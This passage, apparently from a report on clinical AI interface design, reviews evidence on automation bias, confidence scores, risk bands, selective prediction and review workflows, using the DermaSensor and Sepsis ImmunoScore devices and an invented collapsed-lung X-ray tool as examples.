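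Later studies often measured trust, which can rise without any gain in accuracy. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, reported trust and diagnostic performance separately. Explanations such as heat maps increased clinicians' trust or confidence in 24 of 33 assessments. Diagnostic performance improved in 23 of 34 studies, but some of these tested the explanation together with the AI's answer. In one, accuracy rose from 82.5% to 88.5% with an AI aid that included explanations, but the answer alone might have produced the same gain. In another study, trust fell, as a designer should want, because the explanations highlighted the wrong parts of the image.

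An experiment with spinal MRI scans shows why higher trust can be hard to interpret. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, nine physicians reviewed outlines that an AI model had drawn on the scans, with and without a display of the model's uncertainty.

| | Without uncertainty | With uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Trust (1 to 5) | 3.2 | 3.8 |
| Rated quality of the outline (1 to 5) | 3.4 | 3.7 |
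| Review time | 45.2 seconds | 38.6 seconds |

Physicians who saw where the model's output was uncertain trusted it more and finished sooner. They may have checked the uncertain areas more efficiently or the rest less carefully. None of the three measures distinguishes these explanations. Trust rose most among the resident physicians, from 2.8 to 3.7, and earlier experiments suggest that less experienced clinicians are also the most likely to follow a wrong output.

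A clinician's confidence in her own reading can also change while her answer stays the same. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents reread mammograms after seeing AI output. Their confidence changed in 19.2% of readings, usually upwards, but their classification changed in only 9.7%. The study had no group that reread the images without AI, so rereading alone may explain part of the increase.

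Clinicians' agreement with an AI can rise as their trust in it falls. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine*, another review, describes an experiment on diagnosing strep throat by video. Clinicians gave the Centor score, a familiar checklist, an average trust rating of 4.95. They rated AI advice 4.65 when it included performance figures and 4.62 when it showed how much each finding contributed. Greater agreement with the AI was associated with lower trust. The AI advice was always correct, so the experiment could not show whether any display helped clinicians reject a wrong answer.

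Showing a graded score does not seem to be enough to prevent uncritical acceptance. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) gave clinicians scores from 0 to 100 on a colour bar running from "unlikely" to "likely". Clinicians chose the right treatment 62% of the time without AI and 50% of the time when the score was wrong. The experiment did not test a label without a score, so the colour bar may still have done less harm than a label would have.

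To find out whether a format improves judgement, a team should compare how often users accept correct outputs with how often they accept wrong ones. If both rates rise, the format has mainly made users more trusting.

### Learning to correct a misleading score

Doctors might learn to discount a confidence score that is always too high. *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) tested this idea with 200 members of the public. Participants saw an animation of dots in two colours, an AI's answer about which colour had more dots, and the AI's confidence in that answer. They judged whether the answer was right and immediately found out. The two colours always had equal numbers of dots, so participants could succeed only by learning what the confidence figures meant.

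| How the AI's confidence related to the truth | Participants' accuracy, trials 1–10 | Trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed, so that high confidence meant a probable error | 42% | 69% |

Within 50 trials, people corrected for scores that were too high or too low. Reversed scores were much harder to correct for, and 44% of participants in that group failed to reach 60% accuracy over the last 20 trials.

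Li and Steyvers explain the learning with the same kind of equation that statisticians use to measure calibration:

log-odds of believed accuracy = b + w × log-odds of displayed confidence

Here b is the person's general trust in the AI and w is how strongly she responds to its confidence figures. After each answer, she compares the outcome (1 if the AI was right, 0 if it was wrong) with the probability she believed:

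new b = old b + learning rate × (outcome − believed probability)

The model updates w in a similar way. Suppose a participant takes "90%" at face value, so b is 0 and w is 1, and the AI is then wrong. The gap is 0 − 0.9 = −0.9. With the average learning rates of the group that saw inflated scores, b falls to −0.41 and w to 0.90, and the participant would now read "90%" as about 83%.

This learning depends on feedback, which participants received after every trial. An emergency doctor who reads 20 X-rays a shift would need about 43 shifts to see 50 of the invented tool's flags, often without feedback. The participants' task was also easier because the inflated scores separated right answers from wrong ones very well, and they only had to move their cut-off from 50% to 75%. By contrast, the invented tool's uncorrected "90%" is right only 8% of the time.

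Li and Steyvers suggest that designers may be able to tolerate more miscalibration in confidence scores if people can learn to correct for it. This is a poor trade-off for a medical device, because participants who saw inflated scores accepted 62% of the AI's wrong answers in the first ten trials, and in a hospital those early mistakes would affect patients. A doctor who has learned to ignore high scores might also keep ignoring them after an update has corrected them, so the manufacturer should tell users when the meaning of the score changes.

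### DermaSensor's score from 1 to 10

DermaSensor is a handheld device that shines light on a suspicious skin lesion to help doctors who are not dermatologists decide whether to refer the patient. According to the FDA's decision summary, reproduced by Innolitics, the device shows "Monitor" for a negative result and "Investigate Further" for a positive one. A positive result also comes with a score from 1 to 10 for how closely the lesion's signal resembles those of malignant lesions.

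Doctors biopsied all 1,579 lesions in the main study. The table gives the share that were skin cancers or highly atypical moles. The "Monitor" row was calculated from the study's totals.

| Output | Lesions | Cancer or highly atypical mole |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | 291 | 3.4% |
| Investigate Further, 1 | 202 | 6.4% |
| Investigate Further, 2 | 213 | 3.3% |
| Investigate Further, 3 | 177 | 8.5% |
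| Investigate Further, 4 | 132 | 10.6% |
| Investigate Further, 5 | 103 | 11.7% |
| Investigate Further, 6 | 104 | 24.0% |
| Investigate Further, 7 | 117 | 28.2% |
| Investigate Further, 8 | 101 | 25.7% |
| Investigate Further, 9 | 77 | 40.3% |
| Investigate Further, 10 | 62 | 61.3% |

The observed cancer rate for lesions scoring 5 out of 10 was 12%, but a doctor could easily read that score as a 50% chance of cancer. Lesions with a score of 2 were malignant about as often as those marked "Monitor", but they were marked "Investigate Further", so she could assume that their risk was very different.

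Ten levels also suggest more precision than the device has. When doctors scanned the same lesion twice, scores from 1 to 8 matched less than 37.5% of the time, and even a score of 10 matched only 62.5% of the time. Three bands would fit the evidence better. In the main study, 7% of lesions scoring 1 to 5 were malignant, compared with 26% of those scoring 6 to 8 and 50% of those scoring 9 or 10. A second scan would probably change the band less often than it changes the score.

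The FDA warns that these rates depend on how common skin cancer was in the study and do not predict the rates elsewhere. That may explain why the score measures similarity instead of probability. The company's own description, in DermaSensor (2026), is looser, saying that higher scores correspond to "greater risks of malignancy". This is true of the study as a whole, but it makes the score easier to mistake for a probability.

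The device did help doctors find cancers. In a study of 108 primary care doctors, sensitivity rose from 82.0% to 91.4% with the device's output, while specificity fell from 44.2% to 32.4%. But the study compared the whole output with no output, so it cannot show whether the score added anything to the two labels. In the final usability test, all 30 participants understood that they should not diagnose skin cancer from the device alone. The FDA's summary does not report what they thought a score of 5 meant.

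### The Sepsis ImmunoScore's four bands

The Sepsis ImmunoScore estimates the risk that a hospital patient has sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, or will develop it within 24 hours. According to the FDA summary in Innolitics' *Sepsis ImmunoScore*, the device combines up to 22 measurements into a score from 0 to 100 and one of four bands. The last column of the table leaves out patients who already had sepsis when the result arrived.

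| Band and score | Official interpretation | Had or developed sepsis | Developed sepsis after the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low, below 12.2 | "Sepsis unlikely" | 3.0% | 2.2% |
| Medium, 12.2 to 30.6 | "Sepsis possible" | 12.7% | 5.5% |
| High, 30.6 to 87.2 | "Sepsis likely" | 36.6% | 14.2% |
| Very high, above 87.2 | "Sepsis very likely" | 69.7% | 50.0% |

The bands rank patients correctly by risk, but their wording overstates that risk. Almost two thirds of the patients in the "Sepsis likely" band did not have sepsis. A doctor who treats the band as a forecast for those patients would be further off, because only about one in seven of them went on to develop sepsis.

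Doctors could also mistake the number for a probability, because the sample screen shows a large "92" above the words "score for sepsis within 24 hours". The labelling includes a warning that a score of 20 does not mean a 20% chance, but it only helps doctors who have read it and remember it.

Bands also hide how far apart scores are. When the manufacturer compared fresh and frozen blood samples, three patients changed band although their scores moved by less than 0.4 points. Two of them moved between "possible" and "likely". Meanwhile, patients scoring 31 and 87 are in the same band. A good reason to keep the score beside the band is that it lets the doctor notice both problems.

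The screen also helps by listing the measurements that raised or lowered the score, along with any that were missing, so the doctor can spot an implausible blood pressure. It shows "No Result" if a required measurement does not arrive in time.

The FDA's order classifying the device lists over-reliance and misinterpretation as risks. It requires devices of this type to provide, with their output, the information needed to interpret it, including a summary of the validation results. On the sample screen, that information is behind a link labelled "How does it work and what does it mean?", which a busy doctor may never click. One extra line, such as "37 of 100 patients in this band had or developed sepsis", would show her the most important fact without a click.

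### The objection that clinicians misuse probabilities

If clinicians ignore or misread probabilities, a simple label might be safer. Some evidence supports this view. The review of explanation methods describes emergency physicians who did not change their diagnoses after receiving AI predictions. Clinicians may also ask for figures that do not answer their question. In *Primary Care Doctors’ Perspectives and Experiences With a Chest X-Ray AI Triage*, one doctor wanted to know an AI tool's sensitivity and specificity before trusting it, although neither figure gives the chance that a flag is right.

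Another doctor in that study found the tool's high sensitivity reassuring, because a "normal" result was then most likely to be correct. With the invented tool, 99.9% of unflagged patients would indeed have no collapsed lung. But 99% of all the patients have no collapsed lung, so most of her reassurance should come from the rarity of the condition. On a ward where half the patients had a collapsed lung, almost 10% of those the same tool left unflagged would have one.

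There is also good evidence that people use numbers when they see them. The pathologists in Rosbach and colleagues' study gave the model's estimate almost as much weight as their own. Participants in Tschandl's study became more accurate when they saw a probability for each diagnosis, and those in Li and Steyvers' study learned to correct misleading scores.

There is therefore stronger evidence that users misread confidence numbers than that they ignore them, and a label without a number does not prevent misreading. A doctor who sees "collapsed lung suspected" still has to decide how seriously to take it, with less information. The objection does apply to unexplained numbers such as DermaSensor's score, because users have to guess what the numbers mean. A count such as "8 of 100" leaves less to guess, though a team should still ask its own users what they think it means.

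### When each format is the better choice

| Format | Better choice when |
|---|---|
| Bare label | The response is the same at any probability, such as moving an X-ray up the queue |
| Percentage | Local outcomes confirm the figure and users know what level calls for action |
| Risk band | Each band calls for a different action and the observed rates differ clearly |
| Score with observed rate | The disease is rare, or the score is not a probability, and the maker has enough recent cases from similar patients |
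| Interval | The output is a measurement and the range might cross a treatment threshold |
| Set of diagnoses | Several diagnoses need different treatment and the team has checked coverage for each |
| Highlighted region | The doctor can confirm or reject the finding by looking at that part of the image |
| Worded doubt | The software can give a specific reason that the doctor can check |

For the collapsed-lung tool, the best choice is probably to show an observed rate and outline the suspected lung edge. A flag could read "About 8 of 100 X-rays like this one showed a collapsed lung; the average is 1 of 100". The highest-scoring flags would read "about 48 of 100". The outline shows the doctor where to check, and the rate makes her less likely to accept the flag without checking.

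An unflagged X-ray needs different wording, such as "Not flagged. This tool misses about 1 in 10 collapsed lungs." This reminds the doctor that she still needs to read the X-ray herself. "About 1 of 1,000 X-rays like this one showed a collapsed lung" would be equally accurate, but it would give her a reason not to look.

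## When the device should withhold its output

The displays compared so far all put a result on the screen, but some outputs are so unreliable that the doctor might do better without them. Selective prediction is a design in which the device withholds its least reliable outputs and tells the user so. It needs an estimate of each output's reliability, a threshold below which the output does not appear, and a message to the user. Kompa, Snoek and Beam (2021), in *Second opinion needed*, write the rule in this form:

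show f(x) if g(x) ≥ h; otherwise withhold it

Here f(x) is the output for image x, g(x) is its estimated reliability and h is the threshold. The estimate can come from the calibrated score or from a separate check for unfamiliar images.

One way to set the threshold is to assign a penalty of 1 for showing a wrong output, 0 for showing a correct one and α, a number between 0 and 1, for withholding an output. The average penalty for showing an output is then its probability of being wrong, so the device should withhold any output for which that probability exceeds α. A team that considers five withheld outputs as bad as one wrong output would set α at 0.2.

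### Coverage and remaining errors

Two figures describe the result:

coverage = outputs shown ÷ all outputs

error rate among shown outputs = wrong outputs shown ÷ outputs shown

Suppose a hospital uses the hypothetical collapsed-lung tool on a ward for patients recovering from chest surgery. Collapsed lungs are common there and the X-rays are hard to read, so 100 of the tool's 1,000 outputs are wrong.

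| Outputs withheld | Coverage | Wrong outputs still shown | Error rate among shown outputs | Correct outputs withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100 | 10% | 0 |
| 100 | 90% | 60 | 6.7% | 60 |
| 200 | 80% | 40 | 5% | 140 |
| 400 | 60% | 20 | 3.3% | 320 |

Withholding the least reliable 200 outputs removes 60 errors and leaves 40 in the remaining 800, or 5%. The first 100 withheld contain 40 errors, the next 100 contain 20, and the 200 after those contain only 20. With α at 0.2, the team would stop withholding somewhere in the second hundred, where the chance of error falls below 20%. Even then, most of the withheld outputs are correct.

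A team can also choose the error rate it wants and accept whatever coverage results. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) did this in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, using a large collection of everyday photographs. They counted an output as an error if the right label was not among the network's top five. To guarantee an error rate of at most 2%, they had to withhold about 40% of the outputs.

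Some medical models need to withhold far fewer outputs. In *Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction in Brain-Tumour MRI Classification*, a model misclassified 34 of 1,000 test images. Withholding 18 outputs caught 12 of these errors and lowered the error rate among shown outputs from 3.40% to 2.24%, though the other 22 errors would still have reached the screen. Two thirds of the withheld outputs were wrong, compared with 30% in the invented example.

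A low error rate among shown outputs can also be misleading, because the easiest cases are often the healthy ones. *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains* reports that accuracy on one set of digestive-tract images rose from 68.3% to 85.2% when the model kept only the quarter of its predictions with the highest certainty. Within that quarter, it recognized 98.5% of the normal images but missed 39% of the abnormal ones. The other three quarters, which needed an expert, contained most of the abnormalities left to find. A team should therefore report sensitivity and specificity at each level of coverage.

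### Gains calculated from separate decisions

Researchers have often estimated the benefit of withholding output by combining decisions that clinicians and a model made separately. *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses* (Farzaneh, Ansari and colleagues, 2023) compared how well nine physicians and an AI model detected signs of a severe form of lung failure on 414 chest X-rays. The model's score was close to 50% on about a fifth of the images. On those, physicians were right 69.8% of the time and the model 59.6%. If the model had decided the clear cases and left the rest to a physician, accuracy would have been 86.9%, compared with 84.7% for the model alone and 80.8% for physicians alone.

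In *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026) simulated a similar arrangement for predicting deaths, intensive care admissions and readmissions. When the model was better than the clinicians, suppressing its unreliable predictions improved overall performance without widening differences in error rates between patient groups. The clinicians' judgement alone was often at least as fair when they were better than the model.

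These calculations assume that a clinician who learns the device has withheld its result will decide exactly as she would if the hospital had no device.

### What clinicians did when the AI withheld its prediction

Jabbour and colleagues tested that assumption with 259 clinicians in nine US states. The clinicians read cases based on 45 real patients with acute respiratory failure, a dangerous shortness of breath. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), any combination of these, or none. The AI scored each condition separately, and the clinicians decided whether to give antibiotics, diuretics or steroids.

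Every clinician completed three cases without AI and then six with it. The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see every prediction and 134 to use a version that withheld some. The second group saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of each withheld prediction, but could still see the AI's other predictions for the same patient.

The mechanism used the patients' known diagnoses to choose what to hide, which no real device could do. Jabbour and colleagues write that it hid every wrong prediction, along with enough correct ones to make up about 11% of those hidden. Their appendix reports 91% accuracy for the predictions left on screen, so a few errors apparently remained visible. Even so, the mechanism probably identified wrong predictions far better than a real reliability estimate would.

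The table covers only the decisions for which the mechanism would withhold the prediction.

| | No AI | Predictions shown, nearly all wrong | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Missed treatments, among patients who needed them | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unnecessary treatments, among patients who did not | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Wrong predictions had lowered accuracy by 12 points, and withholding the predictions recovered 5 of them. Unnecessary treatment returned almost to its original level. But clinicians who knew that the AI had withheld a prediction missed treatments about as often as those who saw a wrong one.

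The message was therefore not neutral. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have taken it as a sign that the patient did not have the condition. Before starting, each clinician in this group had to confirm that a withheld prediction could mean the condition was present or absent, but they may have forgotten this by the sixth patient. Another possibility is availability bias, the tendency to judge something likelier because it comes to mind easily. If the screen shows a high score for pneumonia and nothing for heart failure, the clinician may think mainly about pneumonia.

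The evidence for extra missed treatments is less firm than it appears from the table. The increase from 31% to 42% was statistically significant, but the 95% intervals are wide (22% to 42% and 31% to 53%). Diagnostic accuracy, the preregistered main outcome, was 63% without AI, 53% with wrong predictions and 62% with predictions withheld, so it recovered almost completely. Missed diagnoses rose from 39% to 46%, which was not significant, while false diagnoses fell from 28% to 21%. That pattern looks more like reluctance to diagnose than poorer judgement. All participants also did the cases without AI first, so practice or tiredness may explain part of the change.

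Experience with AI may affect how clinicians respond when a device withholds its output. Among the 181 clinicians who said they had never used a decision support tool in practice, missed treatments rose by 13 points when the AI withheld its prediction. Among the 78 who had used one, they rose by 2 points. This comparison was exploratory, and the researchers did not test it for significance. The experienced group was also older and included more physicians, so familiarity with AI may not be the cause of the difference. Longer medical training did not seem to help, because missed treatments rose about as much among physicians as among nurse practitioners and physician assistants.

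The clinicians completed a 20-minute online survey, in which they could not re-examine patients and their mistakes could not harm anyone. Greater pressure in a hospital might make them check more carefully or rely more on the AI. Half of the cases with AI contained at least one prediction that the mechanism would hide, so the message appeared far more often than it would with most devices.

### How missed treatments reduce the gain

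On the surgical ward, the tool withholds 200 outputs, 60 of them wrong. If 100 of those 200 patients need treatment, and the tool is wrong for 30 of them and 30 of the other 100, Jabbour and colleagues' rates give these rounded totals.

| | Missed treatments | Unnecessary treatments | All wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool shows all 200 outputs | 34 | 45 | 79 |
| Tool withholds them, and doctors decide as they would without it | 31 | 40 | 71 |
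| Tool withholds them, and doctors respond as in the experiment | 42 | 41 | 83 |

The first row applies the higher error rates only to the 60 wrong outputs. It assumes that the 140 correct ones give doctors no help, which favours withholding.

In a simulation like those above, withholding would prevent 3 missed treatments and about 5 unnecessary ones compared with showing every output. If missed treatments rise from 31% to 42%, withholding would instead add 8 missed treatments while preventing about 4 unnecessary ones. The error rate among shown outputs would still be 5%, so a team that looked only at that figure would think the design had worked.

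Whether withholding helps depends on how many of the withheld outputs are wrong. If all 200 were wrong, withholding them would reduce wrong decisions from 96 to 83, about half the improvement that a simulation would predict. The two designs break even when 48% of the withheld outputs are wrong. The brain-tumour model would exceed that threshold, but the invented tool would not. The 48% is only a rough guide because it comes from one experiment on a different task and counts both kinds of error equally. But it suggests that a device should withhold an output only when that output is at least about as likely to be wrong as right.

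### Warnings, repeat images, second readers and silence

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, compared several ways of handling an unreliable output. They asked 198 members of the public whether wildlife photographs contained an animal. The AI was unreliable on all of the photographs, and exactly half of its predictions were right. The last two figures in the table are derived from the paper's reported averages.

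| What participants saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Neither the prediction nor a notice | 58.4% |
| A notice that the AI had deferred to them | 61.9% |
| The prediction alone | About 56% |
| The prediction and the notice | About 59% |

The notice helped here, perhaps because participants realized that the photographs were difficult and concentrated harder. The study reports overall accuracy, which could hide a shift towards missed animals. The AI also made only one prediction per photograph, whereas Jabbour's clinicians saw some predictions for a patient and not others. The collapsed-lung tool also makes one prediction per image, but its users and their decisions are more like those in Jabbour's study. Bondi and colleagues do not expect their result to hold for every task, so a manufacturer should plan for more missed treatments until its own tests show otherwise.

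**Showing the output with a warning** is preferable when most of the doubtful outputs are right and the clinician has time for a quick check, such as looking at an outlined lung edge. The danger is that people and models tend to find the same images difficult. Without seeing the AI's prediction, Bondi's participants were right on 66% of the photographs it classified correctly and 51% of those it got wrong. They also followed the AI more when they were less sure of themselves. Doctors would therefore often see a warning when they have little other basis for a decision.

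Asking for a repeat image makes sense when the first image is blurred or cuts off part of the lung, but not when the patient's anatomy is unusual. The device has to check the image while the patient is still in the X-ray room, and staff need a limit on repeats, because each one adds radiation and delay.

**Sending the case to a second reader** suits findings that are dangerous to miss but can wait a little. On the surgical ward, it would add 200 readings for every 1,000 X-rays. At two minutes each, that is almost seven hours of work, and the hospital must decide who does it at night. The second reader needs suitable experience. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, two or three senior readers reviewed each case where the AI recommended recalling a woman the human readers had cleared. Roy, Sossavi and Molière warn in *Artificial intelligence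 in breast cancer screening* that replacing one of the two usual human readers with AI may just move the work to the people who settle disagreements.

**Hiding the output without comment** avoids the risk that a message will mislead users, but it is safe only if they never treat a blank screen as a result. That might be true of an optional measurement tool that clinicians open for a few patients. Hiding the collapsed-lung tool's output would be as dangerous as a lost connection, because the X-ray would appear unflagged.

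The collapsed-lung tool should therefore withhold few outputs, mainly those for images that are unreadable or unlike its training data. It should show other doubtful results with the observed rate and an outline of the suspected lung edge. When it withholds a result, the message should read "No result for this X-ray. A collapsed lung is still possible." This is meant to prevent the most dangerous misunderstanding, that no result means no collapsed lung. Jabbour's message did not include such a reminder, so the team would have to test whether adding one prevents missed treatments.

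## Arranging the work so that review happens

Even a well-worded result can discourage checking if the doctor sees it before she has looked at the X-ray, or if accepting it is much easier than questioning it. The development team determines both when it designs the sequence of screens, while the hospital determines other factors, such as the order of the worklist and the number of patients per shift.

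### Looking before or after the output

A doctor who reads the X-ray before seeing the tool's answer can compare it with her own, but it can still influence her, as the mammography study of radiology residents shows.

In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, ten residents read 112 examinations without AI. Four weeks later they saw the same images with the AI's output and their own first answers, and could change the BI-RADS category, their confidence, both or neither. They changed the category in 216 of 2,230 readings and only their confidence in another 325 (14.6%). They gave a reason for each change.

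| Reason | Category changed | Only confidence changed |
|---|---|---|
| The AI pointed out a finding they had overlooked | 79 (37%) | 18 (6%) |
| They trusted the AI over their first judgement | 70 (32%) | 271 (83%) |
| Other or unclear | 67 (31%) | 36 (11%) |

When the residents changed only their confidence, they had usually not seen anything new in the image. Their average confidence rose from 3.95 to 4.16 out of 5, while exact agreement with two expert radiologists went from 46.6% to 47.6%, a difference that chance could explain. But they recognized 82.3% of the breasts that the experts considered suspicious enough for a biopsy, up from 72.0%. Of the 216 category changes, 131 moved towards the experts' answer and 80 away from it.

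Residents also changed their answers when the AI reported nothing, lowering the category in 67 readings and raising it in 12. They were far more likely to change answers they had been unsure of: the category changed in 27% of readings with an initial confidence of 2, but in under 4% of those with a confidence of 5. Recording an answer first may therefore give little protection on the hardest images. No group saw the AI output first, so the study cannot show which order is safer.

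Reading order can also affect how other people judge an error. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a mock-jury study, published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, in which 282 people read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that an AI system had correctly flagged. The radiologist read the scan either once, after the AI had flagged it, or twice, first without AI and then with the AI's result. Nearly 75% of participants found a breach of the duty of care when the radiologist read the scan once, compared with 53% when the radiologist read it twice. The abstract of an earlier preprint, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, gives the counts as 106 of 142 and 74 of 140.

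The two versions differed in the number of readings as well as the order, so participants may just have given the radiologist credit for a second reading. More than half still found against the radiologist. AJMC (2026) adds that nobody knows whether two readings would reduce blame when the AI misses the abnormality, which is the more dangerous case for the collapsed-lung tool.

The study measured blame rather than accuracy, but fear of blame can change what doctors do. The same team had found that mock jurors were less likely to hold a radiologist liable for agreeing with the AI than for disagreeing with it. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, told Penn State that radiologists therefore have an incentive not to disagree, and that patients undergo unnecessary follow-up as a result. Most of the collapsed-lung tool's flags are false, so its users have to disagree often. A record of the doctor's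 own first reading would at least show that she had examined the image herself.

### Steps that require a judgement

Asking users for their own answer before showing them the AI's output is an example of cognitive forcing, a step that interrupts quick acceptance and makes the user think. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, with examples such as checklists and naming an alternative before accepting a diagnosis. An AI tool can also delay its output or ask the user why the output might be wrong.

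Research summarized in *AI Watchdog* (2026) found that forcing steps reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations did when people made one-off decisions. But three forcing steps failed to reduce bias among 373 people judging whether psychiatric patients would become violent, particularly among participants who disliked effortful thinking. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites findings that forcing can make automation bias worse.

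Teaching clinicians to pause and question themselves, without building the pause into the software, has also had mixed results. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes a randomized trial in which mental health professionals trained this way made fewer diagnostic errors, and another study in which similar training did not help medical students.

*An Experimental Comparison* reports that the steps that reduce over-reliance most are often the ones users find most frustrating. These steps can also become habits. If the tool asks "Collapsed lung: yes or no?" before every result, a hurried doctor can click "no" without looking, and the software will record a judgement she never made. Marking the edge of the lung is harder to do without looking, but it takes longer.

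### Reports that arrive already written

A blank field requires the doctor to decide what to write. In a pre-filled report, an error stays unless she notices it.

Biro and colleagues (2025) had 20 primary care physicians review and edit 18 AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. Four drafts contained serious errors. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports that at least 65% of the physicians missed each error and only one corrected all four. One draft gave general advice about stomach viruses to the family of a child with signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes. Only five of the 20 physicians noticed. Afterwards, 75% said they believed the drafts were safe to use.

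Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent the erroneous drafts unedited. At least 20% must therefore have edited each of these drafts but left the error in, so a hospital cannot treat editing as proof of checking. However, the drafts may not have caused every miss, because some physicians might have mistaken the child's illness for a stomach virus even without a draft.

Clinicians seem warier of drafts in everyday work. In *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), 75 staff at a New York health system used only 19.4% of the drafts. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in live pilots had to edit nearly every draft before sending it. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* found no sign of wholesale copying. Its researchers could not reliably tell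 from the notes which physicians had received the chatbot's material. But this does not show whether physicians would catch a specific error.

Recent studies of AI-drafted radiology reports focus more on speed and quality than on errors that radiologists fail to correct. In *NV-Reason-CT* (2026), radiologists reported averaging 13.13 minutes per CT scan when they could copy and edit a draft, and 26.25 minutes without one. They also said they had missed nothing in their own review, but the paper leaves accuracy and safety to a separate evaluation.

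*Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis* (2025) compared a full written output with a bare label. The full output saved substantial time, but a label such as "pneumothorax" saved almost none, because radiologists still had to reread the image to locate and describe the finding. The full output may save time partly because radiologists skip that rereading.

Good AI drafts make it harder to ensure that doctors review them carefully. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* describes a large chest X-ray study in which evaluators accepted 70.5% of AI reports and 73.3% of radiologists' reports. They found missed abnormalities at similar rates, 18.5% and 17.8%. A doctor who signs such drafts will usually find them as good as a colleague's, but nearly one in five may miss an abnormality.

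Thorough review can use up the time that AI drafting saves. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three physicians changed only about 8.3% of the text in the drafts they checked but did not feel they had saved time, because they remained responsible for every statement and had to verify all of it. In *A multitask framework for automated interpretation of multi-frame right upper quadrant ultrasound* (2026), cases took 0.85 minutes longer on average when a radiologist edited the AI's report than when radiologists only chose between reports.

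One compromise is for the software to draft only the parts that matter least. For a chest X-ray, it could fill in the date, the type of image and the comparison with earlier X-rays, but leave the line about a collapsed lung blank for the doctor to complete.

### The effort of agreeing and disagreeing

Suppose accepting a flag takes one click, while rejecting it requires a typed reason and takes 40 seconds longer. Rejecting all 495 false flags per 10,000 X-rays would take doctors an extra 5.5 hours. A tired doctor could avoid typing a reason by accepting the flag and ordering another scan.

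Making flags easier to reject than to accept would create a different danger. As the risk analysis showed, a small rise in the share of correct flags that doctors dismiss would cancel the tool's benefit. If the doctor has to mark the lung edge to accept a flag but needs only one click to reject it, she will tend to dismiss correct flags when she is tired. Both answers should therefore take similar effort. She could mark the lung edge to accept a flag, or reject it by choosing what the outlined line really is, such as a skin fold or the shoulder blade. *SimClinician* (2025), a simulated workspace for psychologists, adds a third button for deferring the decision, which would suit a doctor who cannot tell whether a flag is correct.

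Showing evidence beside the recommendation helps if it makes checking quick. In five studies with 731 participants, cited in *AI Watchdog*, explanations reduced over-reliance only when verifying the answer took less effort than solving the task alone. An outline of the suspected lung edge meets that condition, because the doctor can compare it with the image in seconds. So does an older X-ray that opens automatically beside the new one. A paragraph about how the model reached its answer probably doesn't meet it. But an outline helps only with images the tool flags. If the tool misses a collapse, the doctor has to search the whole lung edge herself.

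### A nudge towards closer reading

A nudge is meant to direct the user's attention but leaves her free to accept the output at once. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a preprint posted in June 2026, reports a randomized trial with 72 physicians trained in AI. Each assessed six written cases and could consult ready-made advice from ChatGPT-5.1. In three of the cases, the advice contained deliberate, serious errors.

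The trial's design combined a reminder that the model makes mistakes with a numeric rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. The reminder was ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical datasets, shown in the advice panel. According to the trial's registration, three language models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) rated their confidence in the recommendation, and their average rating set the light's colour.

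| Colour | Average confidence of the three models |
|---|---|
| Red | Below ChatGPT's usual accuracy |
| Orange | Above its usual accuracy but below 100% |
| Green | 100% |

Physicians who received the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning than those who saw the advice alone (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), according to the trial's abstract. The interval is consistent with a benefit anywhere from negligible to large. Like the same team's earlier trial of erroneous advice, the trial reports average scores, not how often physicians followed the advice. If the nudge helped only on the flawed cases, the gain on those cases would be about 15 points.

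The physicians in the nudge group saw the accuracy figure and the traffic light together, so the result cannot show which display helped. The light also depends on the rating models detecting the error. The researchers inserted the errors deliberately, and other models may detect those more easily than ChatGPT's own mistakes. If all three models shared a mistake, the light would be green beside wrong advice.

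The maker of the collapsed-lung tool could copy the idea by running a second, separately trained image model and showing a caution when the two disagree. The maker would first need to measure how often both models miss the same collapsed lung.

### When a place in the queue becomes a diagnosis

Triage software is meant to change only the order in which specialists read images. One kind flags brain scans with a suspected blockage of a large artery, a common cause of stroke. In an April 2022 letter, *Intended Use of Imaging Software for Intracranial Large Vessel Occlusion*, the FDA warned that real-world use suggested health care providers might not be aware of this software's intended use. Relying on it for a diagnosis could lead to a missed or delayed diagnosis, injury or death.

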